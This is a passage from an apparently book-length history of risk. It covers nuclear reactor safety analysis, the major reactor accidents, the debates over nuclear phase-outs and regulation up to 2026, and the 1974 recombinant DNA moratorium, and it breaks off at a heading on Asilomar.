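A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. This heat soon falls to a few percent of normal output, but in a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, even 1% is 30 megawatts. Without cooling, the heat can melt the fuel.

Regulators had relied on the containment to hold the radioactivity if a reactor's core melted. In 1966, experts reviewing large reactors planned for Illinois and New York realised that a molten core might burn through its steel vessel and then breach the containment.

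One response was to build stronger containments. General Electric, which made reactors, argued instead for emergency cooling with enough backup equipment that the core would never melt. A government task force agreed, and the Atomic Energy Commission moved its research money from molten cores to emergency cooling. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the commission, objected that this undervalued independent defences that worked in different ways. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, saw that supporters of nuclear power could no longer argue that the worst accident would harm nobody, and now had to argue that it was extremely unlikely.

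The emergency cooling soon came into doubt too. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested it on a small model, and much of the water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The industry replied that the model was too unlike a real reactor. The commission held hearings on the question from January 1972 to July 1973, and opponents accused it of silencing a staff member who disagreed with it. In December 1973 it tightened the rules, for example by lowering the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. Tests that began in the late 1970s on a larger experimental reactor showed that the cooling worked better than the rules assumed, although the critics had been right that nobody had adequate evidence in 1972.

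### Calculating the chance of a melt

Probabilistic risk assessment uses the observed failure rates of components to estimate the rate of accidents that nobody has seen. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to all the ways it could happen. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme.

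Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100 chance each year of a small leak. If it leaks, two emergency pumps start, and either is enough to keep the core covered. Each pump has a one-in-100 chance of failing. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment has a one-in-ten chance of failing as well.

If the pumps fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 leaks, and the yearly chance of a melt is one in a million. But suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a single fault, such as a flooded room, disables both pumps at once. The chance of losing both is then about 11 in 10,000:

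| Outcome | Yearly chance if the pumps fail independently | Yearly chance with a shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leak, but no melt | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| Core melts, containment holds | 0.9 in a million | 9.9 in a million |
| Core melts, containment fails | 0.1 in a million | 1.1 in a million |

The shared fault makes a meltdown eleven times as likely, even though the fault is only a tenth as likely as the failure of a given pump. A third pump in the same room would hardly reduce the risk.

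Analysts who leave out faults that can disable several devices at once can get absurdly low estimates of risk. If five devices each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, all five would fail together only once in a quadrillion times. Around 1970 General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. The commission's staff put it at about one in 1,000, and one of its advisers, Stephen Hanauer, called the company's figure "nonsense". A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

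### The Rasmussen study

In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk properly. The commission's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, another supporter of nuclear power on the commission, did not want Rasmussen to look at consequences until he had convincing probabilities. In May 1973, with little of the fault-tree work done, Rasmussen won Ramey over with a rough estimate that a meltdown with serious health effects was a one-in-a-million event.

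The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, published the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in 1975. Sixty people had worked on the study, mainly on two plants that represented the two common American designs. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, fifty times the experts' old guess. They also found that small leaks, human error and shared faults contributed more to the danger than the large pipe break that regulators had worried about most.

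Rasmussen's team then analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible releases, weather records and census data. They estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody, because little radioactivity would get out. The worst case was 3,300 early deaths, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, the yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was one in a million, the same as the chance of a meteorite hitting an American town.

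The famous comparison with meteorites counted only people who died within about a year, which excluded later deaths from cancer. According to the study's own table, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year could cause about 170 cancers a year, or roughly 5,000 if that rate continued for thirty years. The study put the chance of an accident that soon killed ten or more people lower, at about one in three million. Its reason for leaving out delayed deaths was that there were no figures on them for fires or dam failures, but the omission meant that the chart did not show most of the harm from a reactor accident.

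### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the report so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both critics and defenders. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more. But the group could not say whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, and it was certain that the original report had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

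The reviewers found that the report had treated shared faults poorly and dismissed fires and earthquakes on weak grounds, which would make its estimate too low. It had also used cautious values from the regulations and given operators no credit for improvising, which would make the estimate too high. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, for example, operators had improvised ways to keep the reactors cool. The reviewers also complained that the calculations were almost impossible to follow and that the executive summary, which contained the comparisons with other risks, described the report poorly.

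The nuclear industry's research institute disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the estimates were most likely too pessimistic and that, if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of four at most.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The NRC still wanted its staff to use the method, mainly to compare accident sequences. This distinction was sensible because an error that makes every estimate three times too high does not change their order.

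### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. They also misread a gauge, concluded that the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. According to the NRC, about half the core melted, but no major release of dangerous radiation followed.

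WASH-1400 had not predicted this exact sequence, but *The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2011) notes that the report had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so the incident caused no harm. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about it.

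The accident also resembled the kind of core melt that the study had judged most likely, one that would kill nobody. Cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion, but the study had not counted damage to the plant itself. After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the discredited method gradually came back into use.

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was of a type that the American study did not cover, and it had no Western-style containment building. At low power, the reaction could speed up if the cooling water turned to steam. Because the control rods had graphite tips, lowering them could also speed up the reaction for a few seconds before slowing it. On 26 April 1986 the operators were running a test at very low power, with several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

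Soviet engineers had seen the effect of the rods at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. Two months before the accident, Ukraine's power minister had put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. An event tree would probably not have given a better estimate, because analysts normally ask whether the shutdown system will work or fail, and at Chernobyl it worked and helped to cause the explosion. Someone who knew about the graphite tips could have included this outcome in the tree, but most of the people who needed to know about them had not been told because of secrecy.

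On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The backup generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of them, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power. Three reactors melted down. An air-cooled generator on higher ground survived, and its power kept two other reactors from melting down.

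This accident resembled the pump room flood on a much larger scale, and the hazard was already known. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference*, the American reactor expert David Okrent had listed floods caused by earthquakes as a hazard before 1975. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami might reach more than 15 metres, but the plant was designed for less than 6.

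Fukushima cost far more than the worst accident estimated in WASH-1400, which put the damage at $14 billion (nearly $60 billion in 2011 money) and the chance at one in a billion per reactor-year. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* puts the cost of Fukushima at $166 billion and attributes at least 573 deaths to the evacuation. The two figures do not cover exactly the same costs, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima, while the WASH-1400 estimate was for one. Even so, the study seems to have underestimated how expensive it could be to contaminate a region.

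### Predicted and observed melts

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, we would expect one core melt in that time. Five large reactors have melted, in three separate accidents. The table shows how surprising three accidents would be at different rates, if accidents happen independently:

| Assumed chance per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
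| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1 in 760,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 5 | 88% |

The record therefore rules out the old guess of one in a million as a worldwide average, but it is only weak evidence against one in 20,000. The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, and a rate five times as high, shown in the last row, fits the record well.

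The comparison is only partly fair, because WASH-1400 described American reactors of the 1970s. The United States has had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in that time was 22%, so the American record is consistent with the estimate. It doesn't confirm the estimate, because one accident is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 900. WASH-1400 also warned against applying its figure to later reactors, which it predicted would be safer.

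The observed rate of melts depends on which accidents one counts. Bodanski (2004) describes a partial melt in 1966 at the Fermi reactor near Detroit, an unusual prototype cooled by liquid sodium. Including Fermi and similar early accidents would raise the rate. But operators changed their equipment and training after each large accident, so an average over sixty years probably overstates the present risk. Near misses are much more common than melts, so they give a better idea of the trend. They suggest that Western reactors have become a good deal safer since 1979.

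Manufacturers now claim much lower rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who doubts two of these claims, including the estimate of one core melt in 1.6 million reactor-years for the French EPR design. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in 2000 that American risk assessments assumed plants always met safety requirements, although inspectors reported more than a thousand violations a year.

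Newer designs have better safety systems, so a lower figure is plausible. But as with the calculations about igniting the atmosphere, the chance that the analysis is wrong may matter more than its result. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the analysts missed something that leaves the EPR no safer than the reactors in WASH-1400, that alone adds a risk of one in 200,000 per reactor-year, eight times the published figure.

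### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded that better calculations would not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two features of a system make some serious accidents inevitable. The first is complex interaction, where small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot see at the time. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so people have no time to work out what is happening.

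Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both tight coupling and complexity. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact in simple ways, while a university is complicated but a mistake in one department rarely spreads to another within minutes. He thought that managers of systems with both traits face contradictory demands. Operators must use their own judgement to handle unexpected combinations of failures, but they must also follow central instructions exactly because the system is tightly coupled. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one can interact with the rest. He recommended abandoning nuclear power.

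Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents. They looked at American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant in California. They found that these organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, had people check one another's work, and encouraged staff to report mistakes. The organisations also seemed to avoid Perrow's contradiction by switching between two ways of working. A carrier normally has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

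The researchers had chosen organisations with good records, so they could not show that others with the same habits had avoided accidents. Perrow's theory, for its part, does not predict how often normal accidents will happen, so a long safe period does not count against it. His two features are also hard to measure, and none of the three reactor accidents fits his theory perfectly. Even Three Mile Island, his main example, might not have happened if someone had passed on the warning from Davis-Besse. At Fukushima, a wave higher than the defences was enough to cause the accident without any subtle interaction between parts.

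The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American system for controlling nuclear weapons, which seemed to favor the Berkeley group's theory because it had never caused an accidental war. He found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

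Sagan also found that safety measures had caused some of the danger. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the air base at Thule in Greenland. The bomber's tasks included watching the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. If it had hit the base and the conventional explosives in its bombs had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, much as they would have in an attack. Sagan found that officers often hid or explained away such incidents to protect their units, which made it harder to learn from them.

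He concluded that his findings supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group. They are strong evidence that good records can conceal a lot of danger. But nuclear war did not break out by accident, and a defender of the system can say that the officer on the runway was one of its safeguards. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed any organisation could be free of failures, and that the two theories were not really rivals.

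The record of American nuclear plants since then gives some support to both sides. After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran them set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of failures. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to around one in the mid-1990s. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. WASH-1400 had judged the failure of such a vessel too unlikely to affect the overall risk.

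## Public opposition to nuclear power and the cost of caution

By the late 1970s many people in the United States and western Europe wanted no nuclear plants, although official estimates put the danger far below that of cars or cigarettes. Engineers often blamed this opposition on ignorance, but psychologists who surveyed the public found that ignorance explained at most part of it.

### Why experts and the public disagreed

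In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how much risk people would accept by looking at the risks they already tolerated. He compared each activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefits. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept about a thousand times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things imposed on them, such as the electricity supply. He estimated that conventional power was associated with four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt plant, and used this figure as a standard for reactors.

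Starr's method assumes that people knew the risks and could have refused them. A miner who takes a dangerous job because his town has no other work reveals little about how much risk he finds acceptable.

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists in Oregon, asked people directly. Their surveys in the late 1970s covered 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic group), 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 experts on risk. Each person rated thirty activities and technologies by the risk of dying from them. These are some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is the riskiest:

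| | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' ranking closely matched the number of deaths each year. The League members' and students' rankings did not match even their own estimates of deaths. They ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list, although they thought it killed the fewest people in an ordinary year.

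Many respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, so they were partly responding to the risk of a rare catastrophe. But that risk can't explain the whole ranking if they were ranking by expected deaths. American roads killed about 50,000 people a year at the time, and a reactor disaster that killed 100,000 would have had to happen every other year to match that toll.

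The psychologists also asked about nine qualities of each hazard, such as whether people chose to face it and whether scientists understood it. The answers fell into two groups, or factors, called "dread" and "unknown". Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and usually fatal, and high on unknown if they were new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on almost every undesirable quality. According to the summary *Facts and Fears* (2009), the results also led the group to question Starr's emphasis on choice, since involuntary hazards often have other unpleasant qualities. When psychologists repeated the first of these surveys almost forty years later, with a more diverse American sample, the ranking of risks had hardly changed.

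The surveys may show that the public misjudged the danger because frightening accidents come to mind easily. They may instead show that people used "risk" to cover things a death count leaves out, such as whether they had consented to the danger, whether those who bore it got the benefits, and whether they could trust the people in charge. The experts' scores for nuclear power on the nine qualities were similar to the public's, so they seem to have agreed that it was involuntary and dreaded, but not that this made it riskier. People also had some reason for distrust, since the official comparison of reactors with meteorites had left out most of the cancer deaths.

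Coal smoke is a problem for the view that people opposed nuclear power because they had not consented to its risks. People downwind of coal plants had not consented to the smoke either, and it killed some of them every year, but it rarely provoked protests on the same scale. Demanding a say over a nearby reactor seems reasonable, but ignoring what would replace it is harder to defend.

### Germany from Wyhl to the last shutdowns

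In February 1975 builders began work on a reactor near Wyhl, a village in the wine country of south-west Germany. Many local winegrowers feared that steam from its cooling towers would cause fog and spoil their grapes. Several hundred people occupied the site. Police removed them two days later, but on 23 February about 28,000 people gathered there and retook it, and protesters stayed for most of the year. In 1977 a court in Freiburg blocked the plant because its design did not protect against a burst reactor vessel. A higher court overruled this in 1982, but by then the state government was reluctant to confront the plant's opponents, and it was never built.

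The movement spread, and opposition to nuclear power became one of the founding causes of the Green party. The Greens joined the federal government in 1998, and in 2000 the government agreed with the power companies to close each reactor after about 32 years of operation. Angela Merkel's government extended those lifetimes in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed that decision, shut eight of Germany's seventeen reactors and set closing dates for the rest.

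An ethics commission that advised Merkel supported leaving nuclear power, but its members disagreed about why. Some held that the harm from a reactor accident has no clear limit, so nobody can properly weigh it against other risks. Others did weigh it and concluded that Germany had safer ways to make electricity. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the government kept the last three reactors running a few months longer, until 15 April 2023.

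### Shoreham, a finished plant that never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company planned the Shoreham plant in the 1960s for a site about 60 miles east of Manhattan. It expected to spend around $70 million but spent close to $6 billion.

After Three Mile Island, American regulators required an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, decided that no evacuation could work because the roads off Long Island all run west through New York City. Governor Mario Cuomo agreed, and the county and state refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant's owner replied that most residents would not need to leave the island, and wrote a plan that relied on its own employees.

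The reactor ran only in tests, at up to 5% of full power. In 1989 the company agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar in return for higher electricity rates, so customers paid for much of a plant that never supplied them with commercial power. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, after the company had agreed to close the plant.

### Deaths from nuclear power and its replacements

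The statistics site Our World in Data has compiled deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it uses a low estimate of cancer deaths from Chernobyl. Some critics put those deaths as high as 60,000. Reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours in all, so 60,000 deaths would raise the figure to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still well below gas. The hydropower figure comes almost entirely from one event, the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China. A nuclear disaster could raise the nuclear average in the same way, but it would have to kill about 280,000 people to bring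 nuclear power level with gas.

If Shoreham had run 80% of the time, it would have produced about 5.7 terawatt-hours a year. By these averages, making that electricity from gas would have caused about 16 deaths a year, and from oil about 105. These estimates are crude, and since the fossil-fuel averages come mainly from European plants, the true numbers on Long Island may have been quite different.

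*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) provides the main estimate for Germany. It puts the phase-out's cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The three economists trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid. They then compared the phase-out with a scenario in which the closed reactors kept running, and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity.

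Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths and $12 billion in costs a year. The published cost is much lower, so the 1,100 figure, which people still quote, should be treated with caution. A later preprint that also uses hourly data, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, likewise finds that the closures raised carbon emissions.

One objection is that the model assumes renewables would have grown just as much without the nuclear phase-out. If politicians would have supported wind and solar power less without it, the model overstates the cost of the phase-out. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, says the result holds even after allowing for faster investment in renewables, but it is hard to model what German politicians would have done otherwise. He also accepts that the benefits, a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, are hard to measure.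 In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

Accident risk alone would justify the cost only if it were very high. If a German accident cost as much as Fukushima, roughly €150 billion, the ten or so reactors closed in this period would have had to cause one every 19 to 50 years, or one per 190 to 500 reactor-years. Worldwide, there have been three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, an accident ten times as expensive would give an expected loss of about €2.2 billion a year, much closer to the low end of the cost estimate. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how bad the worst accident could be.

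### Why reactors became so expensive

New safety rules raised the cost of nuclear power, particularly when regulators changed them during construction and builders had to tear out finished work. Supporters of nuclear power often blame its cost on these rules, but high interest rates also made every delay more expensive in the late 1970s and 1980s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected.

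Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American nuclear construction costs and found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the supervision was presumably a response to regulation, so nobody can separate the causes completely. Reactors in South Korea became cheaper over time, probably because builders there repeated standard designs, which suggests that strict safety requirements need not make costs rise indefinitely.

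The county's opposition delayed the Shoreham plant by several years, but the company had also enlarged the design after planning began, and an emergency generator's crankshaft broke during testing in 1983. New York's utility regulators ruled that about $1.4 billion of the spending was imprudent.

### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Pauling and Teller's argument over fallout has never quite ended. The linear no-threshold model assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, however small. By a common estimate, a dose of 10 rem gives about one person in 100 a cancer they would not otherwise have had. If the model is right, 0.1 rem, the annual American limit for a member of the public, would cause such a cancer in one person in 10,000.

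Predictions of cancer from low doses of radiation are nearly impossible to check directly, because about 40% of Americans develop cancer anyway. Among 100,000 people who each received 0.1 rem, we would expect 10 extra cases on top of 40,000, while random variation would be about 155 cases. Among ten million people at the same dose, we would expect 1,000 extra cases and a random variation of about 1,500.

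Critics therefore rely on evidence from higher doses and from biology. Devanney argues in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient* that cells repair damage well when a dose is spread over time. He also cites the study of about 85,000 atomic bomb survivors, where recent analyses found that risk rose more steeply at higher doses than a straight line would predict. That would make low doses less dangerous than the linear model implies, though not necessarily harmless. Supporters of the linear model point to studies that found more cancer among nuclear workers who received small doses over many years, but Devanney considers that evidence circular.

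Under the linear model, the risk of death rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small, so evacuating a large area after an accident can seem right. But the evacuation at Fukushima caused hundreds of deaths. Estimates of deaths from air pollution usually also extrapolate a known effect to low levels of exposure. Anyone who rejects the linear model because it multiplies tiny risks by large populations has the same reason to be wary of the estimated death toll from German coal.

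### The reform of the American regulator

For about fifty years, American rules have included the principle of ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators must keep radiation doses below fixed limits and reduce them further where reasonable. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations completely and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk.

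The NRC kept the linear no-threshold model, concluding that the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). But in July 2026 it proposed to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and to require specific protective measures as a worker's potential dose rises. WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule that drivers under a 55 mph limit must also go "as slow as reasonably achievable". Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, thinks ALARA was a fair idea but led to ever stricter demands. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says that without it, companies would lose their incentive to protect people beyond what the dose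 limits require.

McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the dose limits will not change and that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA. The proposed rule would keep the main limits at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public, but it would let some workers exceed their limit in special circumstances, and Mondaq lists higher public dose thresholds among the rule's other changes. The rule could take effect early in 2027.

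Lyman's argument is strongest for workers. By the common estimate, receiving 5 rem a year for ten years would raise a person's chance of cancer by about 5 percentage points. Few workers now receive close to that much, perhaps partly because of ALARA. Nieh is right that "reasonable" is vague, but the NRC could have kept the standard and defined it more precisely. Its cost-benefit guidance already values preventing one rem of exposure to one person at about $5,200. Nieh expects little change at existing plants and hopes the rule will speed up the design of new ones. If supervision and poor productivity caused much of the rise in construction costs, dropping ALARA may save only a modest amount.

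In October 2026 the NRC also changed its reactor reviews to let applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department projects. Supporters called the old process slow and expensive, while critics feared that the change would weaken civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks".

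In November the NRC set strict deadlines for the hearings in which opponents can challenge a licence, as Suffolk County did over Shoreham. The most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the agency dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have made challenges harder for local groups.

The same month, the NRC moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members had pressed the issue of molten cores in 1966. Under the new rule, the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports an expected saving of at most about $390,000 a year, far less than the cost of missing one serious fault. The committee's chairman supports the change,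 and the NRC can still ask for particular reviews.

### Restarting closed reactors

Nieh justifies the reforms partly by pointing to the electricity that AI data centres need. Technology companies have also agreed to buy power from closed reactors if their owners can restart them. Microsoft signed a contract in 2024 for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019, and Google signed one in 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa.

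The Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, is further along. Its planned customers are two power cooperatives, not data centres. The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?* puts the public support at a $1.5 billion federal loan guarantee, $1.3 billion for the cooperatives and $300 million from the state.

Holtec, the owner of Palisades, had never operated a nuclear plant before. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees during loading, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). Nearby residents called Holtec's plan for removing the assembly untested and unsafe, but regulators approved the plan and workers removed the assembly successfully. WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026) reports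 that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said in October that the plant might restart by the end of November. On 30 November the plant's fuel was loaded but the plant was still in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec has a contract to sell power by 1 March 2027.

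## The pause on recombinant DNA research and the Asilomar conference

By the early 1970s, molecular biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms, and were about to grow it in bacteria. They began to worry about how to contain organisms that could multiply. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's warning that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

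### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In December 1970 his graduate student Janet Mertz began preparing to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. She planned to attach them to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide and sometimes pass to one another. The bacteria would then make many identical copies of the virus's genes, a process called cloning.

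In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course in New York State, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into the population. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes him as calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in people. Many had already been exposed to it, because manufacturers grew polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells and some batches had contained the virus. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that biologists generally believed K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could no longer live outside the laboratory. Microbiologists still worried that it might exchange genes with the strains in people's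 intestines.

Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted other scientists and dropped the plan. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructed the experiments and found that Berg's team joined the DNA in a test tube but never put it into bacteria. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, writes that the team did put SV40 into *E. coli*, but this seems to be a mistake. In 1972 Mertz told a meeting that she had destroyed her recombinant DNA in a steriliser.

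That year Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, also found a much easier way to join DNA. An enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco cut DNA so that its ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way. In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, used the enzyme to join plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and grew the result in *E. coli*. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then did the same with frog DNA. Other laboratories began asking for the materials. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them planned the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up.

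Many of the scientists who had begun splicing genes were trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. They often sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to stop them from swallowing any. When Paul Berg had his staff's blood tested in 1973, everyone had antibodies to the monkey virus SV40, although some of these might have come from polio vaccine contaminated with the virus.

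### The letter of July 1974

On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, published an open letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The signatories also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop.

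"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) called for a pause until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the DNA from spreading. It set no end date, but it also called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers could expect a decision within months. It acknowledged that the pause was a response to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and might prevent some worthwhile experiments from ever happening.

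The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this presumably means nobody reported a breach. Even so, the letter was far more successful than Szilard's 1939 attempt to stop physicists from publishing on chain reactions, which failed when one laboratory refused. Berg's group had the advantage of asking for a short delay in peacetime. Its members also supplied many of the materials, since Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme and Cohen had isolated the most useful plasmid.

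### The Asilomar statement

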